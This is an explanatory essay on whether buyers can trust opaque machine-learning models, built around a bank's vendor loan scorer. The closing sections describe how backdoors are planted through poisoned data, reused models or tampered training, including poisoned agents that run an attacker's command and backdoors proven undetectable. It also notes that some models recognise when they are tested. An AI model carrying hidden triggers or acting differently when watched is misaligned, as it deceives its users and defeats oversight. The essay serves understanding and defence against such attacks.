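# Trusting machine-learning systems as black boxes, and what security assurance can offer

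## What a black-box model is and what assurance means

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and many people use them to get answers in ordinary language. Most users get the model from another company, which often doesn't disclose how it built the model. A system that people know only by its inputs and outputs is a black box, and critics argue that anyone who relies on a black-box model has to take it on trust. Security engineers, whose job is to keep systems working under attack, have long dealt with customers who cannot see inside what they buy. They try to give those customers assurance, which is evidence and argument that give grounds for confidence that a system has a stated property.

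Suppose a bank buys a loan-approval model from a supplier. The bank enters an applicant's income, debts, employment and repayment history, and the model returns a decision to approve or refuse the loan. The supplier says that it trained the model on millions of past loans and that the model beats the bank's present method, but declines to give more detail. The bank must decide whether to rely on the model.

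### A rule that nobody wrote

If the supplier's programmers had written the loan program by hand, the code would contain lines such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income". A reviewer could find that line, ask why the limit was 40 and not 35, and look for the design document that specified it. The program might still have bugs, but a bug would be a departure from the written design.

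Training works differently. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how it works for neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. A network is a large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. An input passes through the first layer, the result passes through the next, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The developer starts with weights that are often random, runs training examples through the network, measures how well the outputs match the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to improve the match. The developer repeats this many times and ends up with a file of numbers. For the loan model, the training examples would be old loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid.

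People chose the network's layout, wrote the training program, picked the data and decided what would count as a right answer. All of that can be well documented, but neither the code nor the design documents specify what the model does with a self-employed applicant who has missed two payments, because the lending rule exists only as the combined effect of the weights.

Trained systems are therefore harder to predict than ordinary software. Ordinary software has plenty of faults, but Rescorla points out that it behaves largely predictably in normal use because programmers wrote its behaviour directly. Nobody can reliably predict what a trained system will do with a new input, even one very similar to the training examples. Trained systems are also harder to repair. A developer who finds a bad refusal has no faulty line of code to correct, and has to change the data or the training and then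 check that the new weights have not made some other decision worse.

### Two kinds of black box

People call a model a "black box" when its owner withholds its workings, but also when nobody, including the owner, understands them. These two conditions have different remedies.

Secrecy is the simpler condition. Rescorla calls a model closed when its structure and weights are secret and customers can use it only through a chat window or programming interface on the provider's machines. The owner can end the secrecy at any time by publishing the weights or showing them to a customer under contract.

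A model can remain a black box even when its weights are public. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as DeepSeek or Kimi, which are the numbers that determine what the model does. But Rescorla judges it impractical for a customer to inspect them and find out whether somebody designed the model to behave maliciously.

Either condition can occur without the other. A lender's confidential scorecard that adds up points for a dozen factors is a black box to applicants but clear to the lender. An open-weight language model's reasoning is obscure to everyone even though its weights are public, and its developer may well have kept the training procedure private. The bank's loan model probably meets both conditions.

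Arguments about disclosure often confuse a model whose internals are withheld with one whose internals people can't interpret. A supplier who refuses to share weights because "even we can't read them" has given a poor reason, since software can still search those weights for weaknesses. Nor does full disclosure by itself give a bank an explanation of how the model decides.

### Degrees of access

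What the bank can check depends on the access the supplier gives it. Black-box access means being able only to send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also includes reading the model's weights and internal activity. Many arrangements fall between the two. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019) mentions systems that combine a public model with private training data, and closed systems built on top of a public model, so that an outsider may know much of what is inside without any access.

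Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels according to the checks each one permits. Applied to the bank, their main categories look like this:

| Access | What the bank gets | A check this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Decisions on any application it sends | Running old applications whose outcomes it knows |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the activity of certain units | Searching for weak spots with more to go on than the decision |
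| White-box | All weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Calculating which small change to an application would flip the decision |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, the supplier's own test results | Looking for errors or planted records in the data |

A bank could have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse. For example, it could read all of the training data without seeing the model's weights, or hold all the weights but know nothing about the loans the model was trained on. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights, which would suit a supplier mainly worried about theft.

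Writers use "black-box" and "white-box" differently, so the label in a contract or audit report needs checking. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as outside the box. The same paper treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum an audit should accept. It argues that answers from the actual system are concrete evidence about that system, whereas a description of how the supplier built it may not match what the supplier is running.

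### Trust, verification and assurance

The US standards agency NIST defines trust as a "belief that an entity meets certain expectations" and that others can therefore rely on it, according to its glossary as reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework. This definition does not require the belief to be justified. The bank might trust the supplier because a rival bank does, or because the sales team was convincing.

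Verification is the activity of checking a particular claim. Suppose the supplier claims that the model refuses fewer than 5 per cent of borrowers who would repay. The bank can run the model on its past loans that customers repaid and count the refusals. In *Building Confidence*, Haugen (2025) writes about safety-critical engineering and treats verification as the source of evidence for a larger argument about the system.

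Assurance is the support that such an argument gives a claim. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, define it as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. NIST's definition, "grounds for justified confidence", makes explicit that the grounds must be good.

Grounds for confidence vary widely in quality. The 1999 edition of the Common Criteria's *Part 3* accepts that a buyer can derive assurance from "unsubstantiated assertions" or from past experience with a product. It instead bases the standard on "active investigation", in which experts examine the product itself. It holds that more effort yields more assurance, and it measures effort by how much of the product the experts cover, how fine the detail is and how formal the method is. The standard's graded evaluation levels are based on this idea.

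According to the Common Criteria, experts are needed because many owners of valuable things lack the knowledge or resources to judge their own protections, and do not always wish to rely solely on the developer's assertions. This reason fits the bank well. An owner who wants to defend the decision to accept a risk has to show that the protections are sufficient, meaning they would counter the threats if they worked, and correct, meaning they do work. Suppose the supplier adds a filter that rejects applications with implausible incomes. The filter may work flawlessly and still be insufficient, because a fraudster can pick a plausible income. It may also be the right idea but incorrect, because the supplier built it badly.

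This scheme only partly suits a trained model. The Common Criteria of 1999 list ten evaluation techniques, two of which compare design documents with one another or with the requirements. Those two are of little use for the loan model, because no design states the lending rule. The others still apply in some form. They include independent testing, checks on the supplier's procedures, verification of proofs, and penetration testing, in which friendly attackers try to break the product.

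Even the most thorough evaluation is also limited in scope. ISO/IEC (2026), the current edition of the same standard, warns that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used. Evaluators also make assumptions about the model's surroundings. If the evaluation of the loan model assumed that clerks verify every applicant's income, and this bank's clerks do not, the result does not apply to this bank.

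### Why security is harder to assure than reliability

A reliable model works under ordinary conditions. A secure one keeps its required properties when someone is trying to break them. The difference lies in who picks the input. Write *D* for the stream of ordinary loan applications and *A* for the set of all applications that an attacker is able to submit. Then:

- reliability is about an average: the probability that the model errs on an application drawn at random from *D* should be low;
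- security is about the worst case: no application in *A* should produce the harmful outcome.

A model can rarely make mistakes on honest customers and still be easy to defraud. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 100,000 applications a year, and its model wrongly approves one ordinary application in a million. Chance will produce about one such approval every ten years, which any bank would accept. But a fraudster who discovers what that application looks like can submit a copy every morning, without changing the model's error rate on honest customers.

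Developers usually measure a model's quality by testing it on examples held back from training, but this method does not help much here. McGraw and colleagues observe that such a test guarantees nothing about data of a different kind, and that attackers seek out the regions of input where nobody understands the model's behaviour. They argue that when there is an attacker, one has to understand the model over the entire range of possible inputs. Trying every input is infeasible. A form with twenty fields and ten possible answers in each allows 10^20 different applications, and a computer trying a million per second would need about three million years.

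No product withstands every attacker, so a claim of security needs a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. The Common Criteria suggest describing attackers by their expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. An applicant who wants a single loan can submit only one form. A dishonest broker who files hundreds of applications a month can compare the approvals with the refusals and work out what leads to approval. An employee of the supplier may be able to alter the training data or the weights. A model could be safe from the applicant but vulnerable to the employee, so the bank learns very little from being told only that the model is secure.

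McGraw and colleagues divide attacks into manipulation, which changes what a system does, and extraction, which obtains secret information from it. They note that each can target the input, the training data or the model. Getting a bad loan approved is an example of manipulation. In an extraction attack, a competitor might send the loan model thousands of queries to build a copy, or someone might try to recover details of the past borrowers whose records were used to train it.

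### What the bank has to find out

American regulators already expect large banks to examine the models they buy. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers validation of vendor products, according to the agency statement quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that it excludes generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models, which would include a typical loan scorer. The guidance is not binding. According to KPMG, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they still can for unsafe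 practices or breaches of law. The bank must therefore make most of the judgements itself, and for that it needs answers to four questions.

The supplier's figures may not show whether the model works on this bank's ordinary cases, because they come from the supplier's data and the bank's customers may be younger, poorer or in a different line of work. The bank's own lending records are also slow to show whether the model works. A default can take years to happen, and the bank can't observe whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

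Applicants and brokers can manipulate the model by shaping its inputs. More seriously, people with access to the model before it reached the bank could have planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs its author can produce.

The bank needs to know whether the model is the one it ordered. Rescorla points out that a supplier that runs the model on its own machines can change it at will, and can even make it behave differently for particular users. The model the bank tested in March may then not be the one deciding loans in June. A bank that receives the weights as a file avoids that problem, but still has to confirm that the file is the one the supplier trained and tested.

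The bank can examine what would happen if the model failed without understanding how the model works. It can ask how much money it would lose before anyone noticed, whether a loan officer can overrule a decision, and how quickly it could go back to its old method. The Common Criteria of 1999 similarly provide for weaknesses that remain in a system, by reducing the damage they could do and watching for attempts to exploit them.

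## Whether opacity forces users to trust without checking

Critics say that a bank relying on a black-box loan model has to take the supplier's word for it. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. The bank cannot see how the model arrives at its decisions.
2. The bank can test the model on only a tiny part of the applications it might receive.
3. The supplier withholds the training data and the details of how it trained the model.
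4. So if the bank relies on the model, it relies on the supplier's word.

The first three statements are often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters misses nearly all of the electorate and still learns roughly how the election will go. Similarly, a bank that runs 10,000 past applications through the model tries almost none of the possible ones, yet it learns something the supplier did not tell it. To reach their conclusion, critics must also claim that such partial evidence is worth little or nothing.

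The conclusion is also ambiguous. One bank might trust a model only because a salesman was persuasive. Another might have evidence for its trust because it measured the model's error rate on the bank's own past loans, even though it doesn't know why the model gets them right. Only the first bank's trust is blind, but critics often apply the phrase "blind trust" to every bank that can't understand its model.

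### The Berryville Institute's case

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a think tank in Virginia, has made this argument most fully from a security standpoint. In January 2024 it published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, which covers the models behind chatbots. In such an analysis, engineers break a system into parts and ask what could go wrong in each. According to the institute's *BIML Results* page, this one lists 81 risks, adapted from the 78 that McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) listed for machine learning in general in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*.

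Gary McGraw, who co-founded the institute, explains in Decipher's *Q&A* that the earlier analysis divided machine learning into nine components, four of which are now inside the language-model supplier's black box. *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024) lists the four as the assembly of the training data, the resulting datasets, the learning algorithm and the evaluation. The supplier chooses what to train on, how to divide the data and when the model is good enough to release. Customers who rent the finished model accept those choices without knowing what they were. The institute places 23 of its 81 risks inside the black box.

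A customer usually cannot find out how far a supplier has dealt with two of the risks that the institute ranks highest. The first is that errors and deliberately planted falsehoods get into the model, because the supplier trains it on text scraped from the web and cannot check all of it. The second is that some of that text came from earlier models, whose mistakes the new model then learns.

The institute's press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), describes customers as "blindly trusting" suppliers to manage risks the customers may not know exist. Few customers can build their own model instead. The Berryville report put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million, and McGraw says the companies holding the largest stores of data have stopped sharing them.

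The institute wants governments to regulate the makers of these models before regulating how customers use them. In a report quoted in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), it calls it "folly" to control how people use language models without controlling how suppliers design and build them. McGraw has in mind something like a food label, on which suppliers would list what data went into the model and how they adjusted it afterwards.

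The totals count entries on a list that experts drew up, not how often anything goes wrong, and another team could have split the same dangers into fifty risks or two hundred. The analysis does show who makes which decisions, and the same division applies to the loan model, whose supplier also assembled the data, ran the training and evaluated the result. But the bank can repeat the evaluation on its own past loans.

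The Berryville report's summary, quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2024), also says that customers have no useful metrics for choosing between language models. This criticism is weaker for a loan scorer, because it has one narrow task and the bank eventually learns whether the loans it grants are repaid.

### Why disclosure does not end reliance on others

An ingredient label for models, like those on food, would make suppliers disclose more, but customers would still have to trust what they disclosed. According to Red Hat Research Quarterly, a software company's research magazine, many of the steps behind a model are undocumented, "or documented but unverifiable". If the supplier writes that it removed all forged records from the training data, the bank has to take its word unless it can check. McGraw also accepts that a list of ingredients would give people some idea of what a model had become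 but would not explain how it works.

Ordinary software has a similar problem even when anyone can read the code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that the machine can run. Thompson's attack works like this:

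1. The attacker alters the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of the attacker's.
2. The attacker adds a further alteration, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both alterations into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the source code.

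Anyone who now reads the source code of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler built with the old one contains the trap. A careful user can rebuild the compiler with a second one from an unrelated maker and compare the results, but must then trust that the two makers haven't planted the same trap.

Even more tools stand between the loan model's documents and its weights, including the training program, the software libraries it calls and the chips it runs on. A bank that read every document would still depend on all of these tools. Thompson's attack therefore weakens both the hope that disclosure would end reliance on other people's word and the critics' suggestion that opacity creates it. Users of fully published software also depend on tools they have not checked, and few people would say that these users trust it blindly. Opacity increases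 that dependence by removing the checks that a reader of the code could have made.

### Using a model that people can read

The bank may not need a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making such decisions should use models simple enough for people to follow. Rudin rejects as a myth many engineers' assumption that these models are less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as income or number of previous offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data that it could then correct.

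Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, working on data from Broward County, Florida, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these holds:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
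- the person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of both correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. The short model also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

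CORELS finds such a list by looking for the rules that minimise

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in the list).

The number λ sets the penalty for each rule in the list. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS did it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

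The bank could try the same thing on its past loans. If a short list of rules did as well as the supplier's model, the bank could use the list instead and see how each decision was made. If the list did worse, the bank would know how much accuracy it would lose by using it. Rudin proposes that governments consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task.

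Suppliers sometimes offer a second program that explains the black box's decisions. Rudin objects that such explanations can't be wholly faithful, since a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the other 10 per cent. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

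Rudin's case is strong for loan forms but much weaker for other data. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. Nobody has a list of rules that could replace a language model, so users still can't see how language models produce their outputs. Rudin's statement that no high-stakes application has yet turned out to need a complete black box rests on one researcher's experience, though that experience is wide.

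### Relying on a good record

If no readable model works well enough, the bank can still check how well the opaque one has performed. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they are still not sure how lithium steadies mood after half a century of using it. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. A patient who had to choose between a treatment with a good explanation and one with good trial results would be wise to choose the second.

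Some writers conclude that doctors should use the most accurate model available, whether or not it is readable. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several of them think putting readability first may be a "lethal prejudice", and it defends readable models against this charge. A more accurate model helps only if clinicians use it, and an earlier version of the paper points out that they may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box.

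A system's track record is also evidence only for the use it comes from. A neural network that learned from hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the same scores to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

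Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a general rule for trusting computations that no human could follow. They have computer simulations in mind, which run through far more steps than a person could check. Under their rule, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They also expect reasons for thinking the process reliable, and name four sources:

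- verification and validation, which check that the program does the intended mathematics and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether several differently built models agree;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Some of this suits the loan model. The bank can validate the model against loans whose outcomes it knows. It can also train a few models of its own and look closely at the applications where they disagree with the supplier's. Verification is harder because the lending rule was never written down, unlike the equations a simulation carries out. Each check also needs its own grounds for confidence, and Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain ends.

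The philosopher Paul Humphreys further objects that one sufficiently grave error can destroy confidence in a program even if it hardly changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer this objection. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into its first flight, the rocket broke up because the software had tried to store a horizontal speed in a space too small for the number. Ariane 4 flew differently and had never produced such a large value.

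Durán replies that errors like this occur when one of the grounds for calling the software reliable was missing, inadequate or incorrect. In the Ariane case, the engineers had not adequately checked that the old software suited the new rocket's flight. On this view, reliability is still a reason for trust, but a success rate alone is not enough. A bank that tested its model on personal loans and then used it for small business loans would be making much the same mistake.

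### Licensing experts without seeing inside their heads

Societies also rely on people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous position paper, gives the example of a surgeon. A hospital has no theory of how the surgeon's brain produces each decision. It relies instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability for malpractice and a procedure for withdrawing the licence. The paper accepts that studying a model's internals gives useful evidence, but rejects the demand that people understand them before anyone may use the model.

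Its alternative is to approve a model for a particular use when six conditions hold: the approval covers a stated domain, someone independent can check the outputs, the user monitors results after release, a named party is responsible, affected people can appeal, and someone can withdraw the approval. Each condition scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. Excellent test results therefore can't make up for the lack of an appeal procedure.

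The paper finds that existing fields meet these conditions unevenly. American credit law does fairly well on appeals and responsibility, because lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. It does badly on monitoring, since the public usually can't tell whether a lender's model is getting worse. Medicine does badly on monitoring too. A review of 692 AI medical devices approved by American regulators found that the documents for only 62, or 9 per cent, included a plan to study performance after release.

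The surgeon comparison shows that outside checks can justify reliance on an opaque expert, but it doesn't show that users of AI models have such checks. The comparison is also imperfect, because a supplier can replace a model overnight after it has been checked, whereas the surgeon who passed the examination is the person who later operates. A bad surgeon also harms one patient at a time, but a fault in a widely sold loan model can affect every bank that uses it on the same day.

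### When someone is trying to cause the failure

These replies mostly concern unintended failures. Nobody designed aspirin or the Ariane software to pass tests and fail later. But someone who plants a backdoor in the loan model will make sure that the model performs well on ordinary applications. The bank's record of good decisions is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because a model without one would have produced the same record. Comparing the supplier's model with the bank's own doesn't help either if the two disagree only on applications that the attacker hasn't yet sent. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a supplier can build backdoors that no feasible amount of outside testing would find.

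Institutional safeguards outside the model work somewhat better. A bank that caps the size of automatic loans limits its losses whether a bad approval came from chance or fraud, and being able to withdraw the model helps in both cases. But monitoring lets the bank respond only to failures it notices, and a fraudulent loan may look like an ordinary default. *The Open-Box Fallacy* also concedes that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims.

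A readable model gives the best protection against hidden behaviour. In a list of three rules, a rule that approved everyone with a certain postcode would be obvious. Publishing the rules would tell fraudsters which facts to fake, but the bank would also know which facts to verify. Rudin responds to the worry about gaming that a well-designed score should improve only when the thing it measures improves. That works for an applicant who pays off a debt to get a better score, but not for one who forges a payslip. Even with readable rules, the bank would still need to confirm that the program making its decisions applies them.

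The claim that opacity forces users to trust without checking is too broad. A bank with only black-box access to a model can find out how the model performs on its ordinary applicants and how much the bank could lose if the model failed. But the bank cannot rule out hidden behaviour planted by someone with control over the data, the training or the weights. It has to rely on the supplier's assurance that there is none, and that assurance could be sincere but wrong if an employee or an outsider had secretly tampered with the training data.

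## How a trained model can hide behaviour from its user

A backdoor in the loan model stays dormant until an application contains a trigger, a feature known to the person who planted the backdoor but not to the bank. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses almost exactly this bank's situation as its example. After the bank has tested the model and found it accurate, the supplier secretly sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves them.

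A trigger can also be a person's identity. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to pick out suspicious returns. The supplier could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass, and another of people whom the office would nearly always audit. Neither list would show up in an accuracy test.

Even without a backdoor, most neural networks make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool the model. Anyone who finds such an input can use it, whereas a well-made backdoor works only for people who hold its key.

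### Where a backdoor can enter

An attacker can change a model's behaviour without access to the supplier's computers by planting examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Language models learn largely from the public web, parts of which anyone can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset. Suppliers often get the smaller datasets for later stages of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. To poison a loan model, which learns from past loans, an attacker would have to get false records into a lender's files.

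A backdoor can also arrive in a reused model. Developers often take a model that somebody else trained and adapt it to their own task. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that any third party can publish models without restriction on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them.

Whoever controls the training run can alter the training program or edit the weights afterwards. In the subtlest case, the attacker changes only the random numbers that training starts from. The supplier's documents could then describe the data and program accurately yet contain no trace of the attack.

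### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. This implied that larger models were safer, because most attackers could not plant enough text to make up even 0.1 per cent of an enormous dataset. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so larger models were trained on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to try to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

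The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. The team measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the phrase. It counted a rise in unpredictability of 50 on its scale as a working backdoor, and the rises exceeded 200.

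The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on selected examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The figure of 250 is specific to this experiment. Gibberish may be easier to teach than misbehaviour that is more useful to an attacker, and users would soon notice it. The 72 models had also been through only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Companies then train their models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive that. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor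 that made a model switch from English to German.

### Whether later training removes it

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that behaviour planted in a model could survive safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the behaviour was more likely to persist in larger models, but Hubinger's team had not planted it during pretraining. The study therefore did not show whether a backdoor from poisoned web text would also survive safety training.

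Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that hidden behaviour planted by poisoned pretraining data can survive later clean training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. Three further stages of clean training then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The hidden behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choosing, which could do far more damage than producing gibberish.

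The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that the victim's computer might well contain, so the attacker would not have to send anything. The table covers the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text, and gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

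| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries gives higher figures than a single try would, but a working agent may well meet a trigger many times. A buyer who tested these models on ordinary tasks would have found nothing wrong. On one set of ordinary tasks the poisoned agents never produced the command, and on another they produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model.

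This experiment used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, since one-thousandth of 100 billion tokens is 100 million. Hu and colleagues also tried one poisoned token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model's success rate was still above zero. The danger grew with model size, but three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about the far larger models that companies sell.

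### Backdoors that outside testing cannot find

An experiment can show only that certain tests missed a certain backdoor. Cryptographers ask whether any test could have found it. Goldwasser and colleagues made this question precise in 2022. They compare an honest training procedure with an attacker's procedure, which produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input and make a slightly different one on which the model gives the opposite decision. The backdoor is then:

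- black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the attacker's model from an honest one by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs;
- white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart even when it can read the complete model, including every weight.

An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It can tell the models apart only if it beats random guessing by more than a margin that shrinks to zero as the problem grows.

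"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one with the matching public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. If one part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the model's normal decision. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

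To see why testing fails, suppose a random string has one chance in 2^128 of passing the checker. A tester who had sent a billion applications every second since the universe began would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a valid signature.

Reading the weights would help the bank somewhat, because an inspector might notice that the model contained a signature checker, which was not disguised. But even with the full weights, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. The form must also have room for a signature. The one described earlier, with 20 fields and ten possible answers in each, carries about 66 bits of information, while standard signatures take hundreds. A standard signature therefore won't fit in a few coarse answers, but it will easily fit in scanned documents or free text.

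### Backdoors that survive a reading of the weights

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, because nothing in the model can look out of place. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it is possible for two simple kinds of network whose first layer consists of random weights. Their main construction uses random Fourier features, a method in which training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

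Each unit in the first layer has a list of weights, which can be pictured as a point in a high-dimensional space. Ordinary random weights form a round cloud of points, but the attacker's weights lie in thin parallel layers stacked along a secret direction, an arrangement cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction can see the layers at once, but the cloud looks round from nearly every other direction. The secret key is a small change to the input along that direction. Adding it to an application reverses the sign of every first-layer unit's output, and so reverses the decision.

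An efficient method for spotting the layers would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and have based newer encryption methods on them. The other construction is for neural networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Nobody has proved either assumption, and if one is false, the guarantee that depends on it fails.

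Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice-based version of the backdoor with ordinary numerical software, so an attacker would need no special cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference between backdoored and clean models. However, passing these tests is much weaker evidence of undetectability than a proof, and the team did not try to reproduce the link to lattice problems.

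This backdoor has a practical flaw, because the attacker adds the same key to every input. An investigator who obtained one application before and after the change could subtract one from the other and recover the key. The signature-based backdoor avoids this flaw, because seeing signed applications does not help anyone sign a new one.

### Why this obstructs proofs of robustness

A bank might want a certificate, a checkable proof that no small change to an application can reverse the model's decision. Undetectable backdoors limit what such certificates can do:

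1. Suppose that an ideal training method always produces robust models, on which no small change reverses a decision.
2. Suppose that an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for this method. The attacker's models look just like the honest ones, but every input has a near neighbour that gets the opposite decision.
3. A sound checker never certifies a model that isn't robust, so it must reject the attacker's models.
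4. If an efficient checker accepted the honest models, its verdicts would tell the two kinds apart, and the backdoor would be detectable after all. So it must reject nearly all the honest models as well.

This obstacle applies to every training method when the checker has only black-box access, because an attacker can add the signature-based backdoor to any model. If the checker can read the weights, the obstacle applies only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, so certificates for other kinds of network remain possible.

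### A backdoor that extra computing power does not reveal

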